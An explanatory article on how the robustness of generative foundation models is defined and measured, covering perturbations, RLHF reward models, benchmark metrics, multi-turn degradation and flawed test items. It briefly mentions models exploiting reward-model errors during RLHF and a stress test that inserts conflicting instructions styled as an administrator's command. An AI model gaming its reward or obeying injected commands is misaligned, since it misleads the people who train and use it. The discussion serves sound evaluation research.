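# Benchmarks and human involvement in evaluating the robustness of foundation models

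## What does robustness mean for a generative model?

Robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps its quality when its inputs, users or conditions of use differ from those its developers built or tested it on. It matters a great deal for foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, because nobody can predict everything people will ask them to do. The best-known foundation models are generative, which means they produce content such as text or images. Developers train them partly on people's judgements of their output, but researchers test their robustness mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule.

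Rewording a question is about the simplest test of a generative model's robustness. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 5,437 short factual questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) had answered correctly, and asked each one again in different words with the same meaning. GPT-5 got about 10% of them wrong. When they tried five rewordings of each question, GPT-5 got at least one of the five wrong for about 25% of the questions.

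Ordinary users probably encounter such failures less often than this. Yu and colleagues generated the rewordings with a small language model that they had rewarded for causing errors, and they used another language model, not a person, to check whether each rewording kept the meaning.

### Kinds of change

In their survey *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) found that robustness is ill-defined. The general definition they took from the literature is that errors in a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, should not hurt its performance. Users change the input, not the parameters, and researchers classify these changes by their source.

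A natural perturbation is a change that arises in ordinary use, with no intent to cause failure, such as a typo, a photograph taken in poor light, or a question that two people phrase differently. To imitate such changes, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a language model reword benchmark questions with mild edits, such as reordering the clauses, swapping in a safe synonym or sounding more casual. They then tested 13 models with random sampling switched off, so that different answers would come from the wording and not from chance. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 37.4% on average across all the wordings, but for 30% of the questions its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed with the wording. The average changed little because the correct answers it gained and lost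 largely cancelled out.

An adversarial input is one that somebody builds on purpose to make the model fail. In the classic version, which comes from work on images, the attacker starts from a valid input $x$ and looks for an $x'$ such that

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x),$$

where $f$ is the model, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the attacker may go. For an image, $d$ can be the number of pixels that differ, the ordinary Euclidean distance, or the largest change to any one pixel. Text has no equally good $d$. The word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and reverse nothing. Researchers who attack text models therefore tend to require that the new text keep its meaning and read fluently, and both requirements call for judgement. The rewordings in *Hallucination-R1* sit between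 natural and adversarial. Each one reads like something a user might type, but a search for failures produced it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a medical chatbot that did well on exam questions may later receive long, anxious messages that leave out the key symptom. Tocchetti and colleagues note that the literature uses "perturbation" and "distribution shift" loosely, since enough natural perturbations amount to a shift. In practice, though, a researcher can create a perturbation by editing a test item, because it involves only the original input and the altered one. Measuring a shift means comparing two whole collections of inputs, which requires somebody who knows what real use looks like.

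A claim of robustness covers only the changes that researchers tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines what models choose to protect, with questions such as one about rain falling on an unframed watercolour and on a dog in a waterproof coat. It also checks 262 reworded prompts and concludes that the results hold for those rewrites, but that arbitrary rewording might still have an effect. Wording is only one of the things that can vary. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that later models depend less than GPT-3 did on carefully chosen examples in the prompt, but can still react to phrasing, the order of turns in a conversation, the requested output format and the available tools.

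### When there is no single right answer

For a factual question the ideal is easy to write down. If $T$ is a change that preserves meaning, Faghih and colleagues want

$$f(x) = f(T(x)).$$

The formula is no use for a poem, a summary or a piece of advice. Two people who ask for a poem about autumn in slightly different words should be happy to receive different poems, and Faghih and colleagues themselves exempt summaries and creative writing from their demand for consistency. What ought to stay constant in such cases is the quality of the output. With $q(x, y)$ for how well an output $y$ serves a request $x$, the requirement becomes

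$$q(x, f(x)) \approx q(T(x), f(T(x))).$$

This definition suits generative models better, but the whole difficulty now lies in defining $q$, which requires someone to specify what a good output is.

*AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe an alien creature and scores the structural novelty of the result. Under the standard wording, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 and GPT-6 Astra 3.07. Under a wording that says the creature "evolved" on its planet, the order reversed, with Astra at 5.07 and Opus at 4.50. Opus scored 6.57 under a third wording, which used "picture" and "organism". Each model wrote only ten responses per wording, so chance may account for part of these differences. It is also unclear whether any of them is a failure of robustness, because a less novel creature is not wrong, and a person who writes "evolved" may well be hinting at the sort of biology they want.

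A robust model should also change its answer when a change to the input calls for it, since a model that gave the same reply to everything would be stable but useless. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tests both whether models keep their answers when they should and whether they change them when they should. When the researchers reworded a problem but kept its numbers and correct answer the same, they found no statistically significant effect on accuracy after correcting for the number of comparisons. Under rewording, the models got some problems right on some attempts and wrong on others, but the share of these mixed results was only 0.9 to 1.5 times the rate at which each model's answers flip when it repeats a problem without rewording. When the researchers altered a problem so that its correct answer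 changed, only 1.7% of the failures repeated the answer to the original problem.

The finding on rewording runs counter to the results from factual questions. One possible reason is that a calculation problem states what the model needs, while a factual question depends on the model's recall. Another is that the rewordings were cleaner than the textbook prose they replaced, which made some problems easier to read. A study that does not compare rewording with repeating the same prompt can mistake random variation in the answers for sensitivity to wording.

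Everyone can agree on which changes to a prompt matter in a calculation, but this is harder in conversation. Faghih and colleagues included rewordings in formal, casual and supportive tones. Tone should make no difference to how a model answers a question about a date, but it should make a large difference to how it responds to a message about a bereavement.

### How people's judgements enter training

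Developers faced the problem of $q$ long before evaluators did. Nobody could write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers asked people to choose between answers and trained models on the choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard version, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

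Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. It writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with a changed final layer, so that it puts out a single number, a score $r$, for any pair of prompt and answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$ as

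$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person preferred the first answer, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person preferred the second, it is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and fitting pushes the two scores harder, in the opposite direction.

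In the last step the language model writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which it started. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for people. If they push too hard against it, they get answers that score well and that people do not like.

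RLHF does not by itself make a model robust. In the standard procedure, people compare two answers to the same prompt but not answers to different wordings of the same question, so a model can get high ratings and still fail the test in *Hallucination-R1*. The reward model is also trained on particular people's comparisons for a particular set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), so its scores for other kinds of requests are extrapolations.

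Developers have also relied less on human comparisons since 2022, when Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses written principles to pick the better of two answers. Lambert describes such AI feedback as having become a default method. A second substitute is a reward that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used such rewards in a small final stage of training for its open model Tülu 3, on about 10,000 prompts. In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with checkable rewards and added preference-based reward models only in a final mixed stage. Since then, developers have also used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade an answer, to approximate a checkable reward for prompts that have no checkable answer.

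It is hard to say how much human comparison remains. Lambert knows of no study that measures the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks, and the companies with the leading models do not publish their full training methods. He thinks AI feedback has not completely replaced human data, and that much of the industry treats human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but more bias. On this evidence, the claim that people are central to making generative models is strongest for style, tone and general helpfulness, and weaker for mathematics and code.

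### The mismatch

The claim comes from a survey by Tocchetti and colleagues, which covers robustness research from a human-centred angle. In July 2022 they ran 156 keyword searches on four publication databases and collected about 100,000 records. Removing duplicates and anything from before 2012 left 35,800 papers. They cut these to 1,800 by reading abstracts, analysed 560 and summarised around 370. Far more of the work was on computer vision than on language. Only a minority of studies involved people, and these mostly ignored the difficulties participants had with their task. Tocchetti and colleagues observe that, although people play a significant part in creating generative foundation models, "research is still centered around benchmarking".

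That sentence is an informed opinion about the field that the survey's 370 papers do not establish, so it deserves less weight than the survey's size might suggest. The search ended some months before the release of ChatGPT. The sentence comes from a short passage on advances made while the survey was being written, with GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 as examples, and it cites one work in support.

Developers turned to human feedback because they could not write down what a good answer is. A benchmark's fixed scoring rule is an attempt to do that, and if the attempt fails in training, we should not expect it to succeed in testing. This argument is strong for advice, explanation and conversation, where the quality $q$ depends on what a particular person needed. It has very little force for arithmetic, where a program can check the result and developers have begun to do without human comparisons.

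### What people can do in an evaluation

"Human involvement" covers several quite different jobs, and the evidence that comes out of them differs as well.

- Users work with the model on some task, in their own words and with their own misunderstandings. They supply evidence about what a person achieves with the model, which can differ from the quality of the model's answer taken alone.
- Judges of test items work before the model sees anything. They decide whether a reworded question still asks the same thing, or whether a changed input should lead to a changed answer.
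- Adversaries write inputs that they hope will make the model fail. An organised effort of this kind goes by the name of red teaming. A success proves that a failure exists, but not that it is common.
- Developers and domain experts look for causes, for example in gaps in the training data or in the features on which a model relies. Tocchetti and colleagues found this sort of diagnosis almost absent from the literature.
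- Raters score outputs or choose between them, much as they do in RLHF.

One person can hold two of these roles. Visitors to Arena, a public website, act as users when they type a question and as raters when they compare the answers of two anonymous models.

The judge of test items is the least visible of the five roles, but the study by Faghih and colleagues shows how much can depend on it. They used a language model and a second automatic filter to remove rewordings that changed a question's meaning, and five annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs of questions. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the annotators disagreed with the automatic verdict on nearly 8% of the pairs. The researchers repeated the analysis with a stricter filter, in which two language models had to agree that the meaning was the same, and agreement with the annotators rose to about 98%. The measured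 instability of the stronger models also fell. For GPT-4.1, the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade across all wordings dropped from 3.1% to 2.0%, so about a third of its apparent fragility disappeared with better vetting. For the much weaker GPT-3.5, the share stayed at about 13%. Faghih and colleagues reasonably conclude that their overall findings survive the stricter filter, but the better the model, the more its robustness score depends on whether someone has checked that the reworded questions keep their meaning.

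## How do benchmarks measure robustness?

A robustness benchmark is usually an older benchmark with altered questions. Researchers take a test set that already has correct answers and produce altered versions of each question. They then run the model on both, score the answers with the same automatic rule, and compare the scores.

The alterations come from a short program (for typos or stray spaces), a template with blanks for names and numbers, or a language model instructed to rephrase. A language model may also change the meaning, so researchers filter its output. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the researchers checked the effect of rewording by having Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of 285 prompts once, with instructions to keep every object, number and option in place. Two other language models compared each rewrite with its original, without seeing each other's verdicts.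 The researchers dropped every rewrite that either model rejected, which left 262.

Scoring is easy when a question has one short answer, because a program can compare the letter or number in the model's response with the answer key. A program can also score code that the model wrote by running it. For longer answers, researchers often use a model judge, which is a language model that grades in place of a person.

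### Ten questions in three wordings

Suppose a test has $n$ questions, each in $k$ wordings, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in wording $j$ and 0 if it does not. Mean accuracy counts every answer equally:

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}.$$

Accuracy over all versions gives credit for a question only if the model gets every wording of it right:

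$$\text{accuracy over all versions} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{j} c_{ij}.$$

Researchers can also compare whole wordings with each other. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy on wording $j$, with wording 1 as the original. Then

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{A_1 - A_j}{A_1}, \qquad \text{spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j.$$

A fall from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms, and the two are easy to confuse in published figures.

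A benchmark might ask a model ten questions, each in three wordings. In this example, the model gets six questions right in every wording, three wrong in one wording each, and the last one wrong in all three.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | right |
| 7 | wrong | right | right |
| 8 | right | wrong | right |
| 9 | right | right | wrong |
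| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Mean accuracy is 80% (24 right answers out of 30). Every wording scores 80%, so the relative drop and the spread are both zero, and the model is perfectly robust by those two measures. Yet it answers only 60% of the questions correctly under all three wordings. The failures on questions 7, 8 and 9 cancel out because each falls in a different column. Similar cancelling kept GPT-4.1's average on SimpleQA steady in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

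Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, bring out this hidden movement by splitting the variance of the right and wrong answers into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\left(\bar{c}_i\right)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}_j(c_{ij})\right]}_{\text{within a question}},$$

where $\bar{c}_i$ is the share of wordings in which the model gets question $i$ right. The between-question part is large when some questions are always easy for the model and others always hard. The within-question part is large when the same question flips between right and wrong, and its share of the total is the model's brittleness score. In the example the total variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Questions 7, 8 and 9 each have a variance of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$ and the other seven have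 none, which averages out at about 0.067. The brittleness score is therefore 0.067 / 0.16, or about 42%, for a model whose spread is zero.

None of these measures can by itself separate the effect of wording from chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their within-question figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Accuracy over all versions also falls as researchers add wordings. A model that gets each wording right with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, gets all three wordings right 86% of the time, but all ten right only 60% of the time. Scores of this kind are therefore not comparable between studies that used different numbers of wordings.

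An ordinary benchmark avoids all this arithmetic by asking each question once. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluation, trace this practice to classical test theory, a model from human testing in which a score is true ability plus random error. They argue that a language model's score needs at least one more term:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i,$$

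where $\phi_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying ability on it, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the particular phrasing $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. The phrasing effects would average out over many questions if benchmark writers drew their phrasings at random from everything that people might naturally type. In practice writers compose one phrasing per question. If they all write in the same house style, the phrasing effects can push the score in one direction, and a longer test will not correct it.

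### Wording and format

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes several early studies in which changing a prompt's format or wording greatly changed the results. Sclar and colleagues (2024) used a method called FormatSpread to compare prompt formats with equivalent meaning and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points. In "State of What Art?", Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks, tested 20 models on more than 6.5 million instances, and found that a paraphrase could change which model scored higher. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older Meta model, which scored 9.4% with the worst one.

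These are extreme values. Golsefid (2026) notes in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that the 76 points, for instance, come from a single task. The models were also mostly small and open-weight (anyone can download their parameters), and people commonly assumed that the problem would go away as models got larger.

Romanou and colleagues tested that assumption on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made word-level changes (typos, extra spaces, words split or run together), padded prompts with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, and added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table gives the resulting drop for five of their eight models, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, not a typical one.

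| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and similar noise hurt the best model in the table nearly as much as the worst. Padding lowered the small Llama's score by more than 21 points, but the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. The models may cope well with rewording, but Romanou and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by tidying them up.

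The figures for GPT-5 probably understate what it can do, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. When they let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step under word-level changes, its accuracy rose, but the average drop shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of these reorderings may be minor, since swapping two neighbouring models still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation with the original ranking was around 0.9 when the researchers split words or put spaces around punctuation, so the order changed very little. It fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 when they padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, which is a substantial reordering. These figures are for prompts without worked examples, and rankings were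 more stable when the prompt included some.

Real messages often contain several kinds of noise at once. In a test with one small model, Qwen3-8B, some pairs of changes to the input lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone.

### Altered mathematics problems

Mathematics problems allow a different kind of alteration, because a program can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024 preprint), which turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with different names and numbers. When Mirzadeh and colleagues ran 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems, scores fell relative to the 100 originals, and they took this as a sign that the models were not really reasoning.

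In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the open-weight models. Their main objection is that 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that cannot handle the underlying problem will tend to fail them all. They therefore fitted a statistical model in which each template has its own difficulty, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change.

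Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. When they controlled for the size of the numbers, the drop in performance was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight remaining models. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model among the eight, the drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it was worse at arithmetic than at reasoning.

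This is a good correction, but it does not show that the other 12 models were robust. With only 100 original questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points, so the test can easily miss a moderate drop. All 20 models are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and none is recent.

Results for newer models depend heavily on the kind of alteration. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Some transformations put the text in cipher or split words into separate characters, which disrupts the chunks in which a language model reads text. On one transformation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and the open-weight Qwen3 scored 16%. All the models did fairly well when the transformation only substituted words. People rarely send chatbots problems in cipher, so the gap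 reflects the limits of the weaker models more than their everyday reliability.

Subtler edits can lower a model's success rate more than simple rewording does. For the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition about how models solve mathematical problems, experts altered problems by exploiting mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions without changing the answer. On one problem, the success rate of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20%. The organisers chose this example to show that such edits can work, so it is not evidence of how often they do.

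Most of these tests apply each alteration at a single strength. Golsefid instead made a ladder of up to five levels for each of seven kinds of change, starting from the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and ending up with 4,473 tests. She defines a model's collapse point for one kind of change as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline. A model that starts at 95% thus collapses when it drops below 76%. Her other new measure, stability, weights each test by $m_i$, the share of the text that changed:

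$$\text{stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i \, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

If a model gets a lightly altered problem right ($m = 0.1$) and a heavily altered one wrong ($m = 0.4$), its accuracy is 50% but its stability is only 20%. However, the weight is a count of characters, so a paragraph of harmless padding gets more weight than one misleading word.

Golsefid tested four models from 2024 and 2025, the strongest being OpenAI's o4-mini. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typos and changes of format well. Every model's performance dropped sharply when she added conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild hint suggesting the wrong operation to a line styled as an administrator's command. It is debatable whether obeying such a line is a failure, since the prompt may not show which instruction the user means. The models failed more clearly on problems with an impossible premise, where all four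 tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out that there was none.

### Information spread over several turns

People often give a chatbot the information it needs over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such conversations by splitting each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions cover tasks such as writing Python code, querying a database, solving school mathematics problems and summarising documents. For example, a problem about a snowball fight begins with a vague question about how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

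A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The system scored every attempted answer, and the conversation ended when the model under test answered correctly or the pieces ran out. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. Results on the list show how much harm comes from splitting the instruction rather than from spreading it over a conversation.

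Cutting the instruction into pieces did little harm when the pieces were given as a list. Across 15 models, scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% in relative terms. GPT-4.1's score fell by about half on both database queries (from 93.0 to 46.0) and summaries (from 26.5 to 13.3), although the first drop was 47 points and the second about 13.

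Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate two ways of getting worse. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the distance between the 90th and the 10th percentile:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task on a good run, but their scores on good and bad runs differed by about 50 points. Switching off random sampling cut unreliability by 50% to 80% when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received the whole instruction at once. It helped little in conversation, where unreliability stayed at around 30 points even when random sampling was also off for the simulated user. This may be because models tended, in the transcripts, to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps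 with guesses, and then build on those guesses when the missing facts arrived.

Few real users give exactly one fact per message, so the test looks harsher than real use. However, in a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got lost even when the researchers split the instruction into only two pieces. The scoring also favours conversation because, as Laban and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of the study, a model gets credit for its best attempt in a conversation but has only one attempt when it receives a single message. They expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, in which the user always supplies everything eventually. This is plausible but unproven, and a real person might also correct a wrong guess, whereas the simulated user's job was only to pass on the next piece.

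Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Letting a model search documents does not remove the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), average scores dropped with every search method tested, partly because splitting a question into fragments changes what the search finds.

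Other studies use a series of separate requests instead of dividing one task across turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which draws on real patients' questions, GPT-5's average grade fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question. GPT-4o started lower but fell by only 8 points, so GPT-5 lost much of its lead. These results are harder to interpret than those of Laban and colleagues, who tested the same tasks whole and divided, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder than the one before it.

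### Faulty and leaked questions

All these measures assume that the answer key and the scoring rule are right. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes how Stanford researchers Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong searched for benchmark questions that break this assumption. They used statistics to find questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong, had a language model examine them, and passed the suspicious ones to people for review. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. This figure does not measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

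One scoring program accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. Such flaws can greatly change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest after researchers revised one benchmark.

Faulty items distort robustness scores in two ways. A wrong answer key makes a model fail a question in every wording. If question 10 in the example above has a wrong key and the researchers remove it, accuracy over all versions rises from 60% to 67% with no change in the model. An overly strict scoring program can make a model look fragile when it is not. If a new wording leads the model to write "5 dollars" instead of "$5", the program counts a correct answer as a failure under rewording.

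Leaked questions are harder to detect. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that saw its problems during training may remember the answers. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a test and has memorised the answers to another 15%. It scores 85% on the originals and 70% on fresh variants. A researcher may attribute the 15-point drop to sensitivity to new names and numbers, when memorisation had inflated the original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic partly to expose such leaks. In their re-evaluation, however, Długosz and colleagues found just two models with a pattern of results that they could explain only by memorised material.

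One defence against memorisation is to keep making new questions. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new variants of mathematics problems with the same final answers, so researchers can reuse the answer key. This protects against a model that has memorised the text of a problem, but less well against one that has learnt to associate a familiar story with a particular number.

### The test set-up

Benchmarks also use software, called a harness, to build the prompt, set the model's options, and extract an answer from the output. Changing the harness can raise or lower a score even when the model and the questions stay the same.

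In their re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, Długosz and colleagues took the eight solved problems that the original test puts before each question and rewrote the solutions in four other styles. Eight models had shown a significant change in score, and for five of them the change was no longer significant in any of the four new styles. Meta-Llama-3-8B often returned no answer when the new style was in plain English. A benchmark that uses only one style would attribute whichever result it got to the model, even though the result depends on the style.

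The rules for ending a task can matter just as much. In *ToolTurns*, a model must call a function named "finish" when it has completed a request. In 56.1% of its dialogues, GPT-OSS instead wrote its answer as ordinary text, which left the request open. Part of its apparent decline over the conversation therefore comes from not following this rule. The benchmark's model judge is also not given the tool outputs from earlier requests, so it may be unable to trace a fact reused in a later answer to its source. Nobody has established how much this contributes to the measured drop.

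Robustness tests are especially prone to such differences because each research group tends to write its own alterations. "Add typos" could mean one typo per question or one per sentence. *perturber* (2026) tries to fix this with a shared catalogue of 68 alterations that any harness can call. It explains that small differences between home-made versions leave robustness figures from different studies "not directly comparable". It cites a drop of up to 12% from *Brittlebench*, but the 23 October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* gives about 21%. Such a maximum can only grow as researchers add harsher alterations or weaker models.

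## Why does research stay with benchmarks?

For their remark about benchmarking, Tocchetti and colleagues cite only one work, an interview study that is not about robustness. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops programs for handling human language, about how their field had changed during their careers.

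The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2022 and May 2023, so participants often had the new ChatGPT and GPT-4 in mind. Gururaja and colleagues chose participants for variety and asked them to recommend others. About two thirds worked at universities and the rest in industry. All had published at least three papers, and only one worked outside the United States.

The scripted questions covered promising research directions, software, computing resources and funding. None mentioned robustness, benchmarks or human evaluation, although the interviewers could ask follow-up questions. Participants brought up benchmark culture themselves, which makes it more credible that benchmarks shape their work. The study is good evidence about the culture of NLP, but it did not measure how often robustness researchers involve people, so its evidence about robustness research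 is only indirect.

By a rough count, Tocchetti and colleagues' outline of their survey lists 21 works on evaluation, 12 on metrics and 10 on benchmarks for assessing robustness, with two works appearing under both evaluation and metrics. The outline has no heading for evaluation by people. Several of the 21 works on evaluation cover mathematical guarantees that no input change below a certain size can alter a model's output, rather than benchmarks. Such guarantees suit a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, much better than a model that writes essays.

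This count is limited because the survey's main literature search is several years old and a study's heading may not reflect everything the study did. For instance, one study listed under "perturbations" used people's annotations to build a robustness test for sentiment classification. It is reasonable to believe that automated tests dominate robustness research, but this evidence is not enough to estimate a percentage.

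Developers do sometimes test their models on people. Anthropic compared its models using crowdworkers' choices in 2022, and Arena collects votes from the public. But such votes, like the comparisons in RLHF, do not by themselves test robustness.

### Comparing results between laboratories

NLP once had no shared tests. The older researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remembered a small community around a few American institutions. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded them without asking for specific results. The researchers showed each other small demonstrations and judged them by eye. This very informal human evaluation worked because everybody knew each other.

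The number of people publishing at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. In 1993 researchers released the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, and began to compete for the best score on it. It is uncertain when DARPA, the US defence research agency, started to demand yearly measurements. One participant recalled that this happened after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001, but others credited earlier programme managers, and one published account dates the agency's change of priorities to the mid-1980s.

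A fixed test lets two laboratories compare their results, which is a good reason to use one. Human evaluations are harder to compare. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic paper on RLHF, crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They preferred Anthropic's model to professional writers about 57% of the time, a figure that Bai and colleagues warn against taking as representative of real tasks. Another laboratory with different workers and writers might get 45%, and neither result would be wrong. Human evaluations have also proved hard to reproduce.

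Comparable scores can still mislead everyone in the same way. Several interviewees praised benchmarks for ending the field's attachment to elegant techniques that performed poorly. Others complained that funders lost interest in any idea that did not score well immediately, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. If they are right, the demand for measurable progress delayed the technology that today's foundation models depend on.

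### Cost and speed

People are slower and more expensive than a scoring program, and a robustness test multiplies the difference. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often people prefer one model to another, to within 2 percentage points. If the comparisons are independent and opinion is fairly evenly divided, the usual 95% margin of error for $n$ comparisons is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}},$$

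which comes to 2 points when $n$ is about 2,400. To get equally precise results for each of ten wordings, the laboratory needs about 24,000 comparisons, and it must collect them again for the next version of the model. Benchmarks need human work as well, since somebody has to write and check the questions, but this work is done once and every later model can reuse it.

Bai and colleagues faced this problem when they studied the robustness of their reward model, which they call a preference model. They would consider it fully robust if it agreed with people even about conversations very different from its training data. They did not expect it to meet this standard, and a language model trained with it can exploit its errors.

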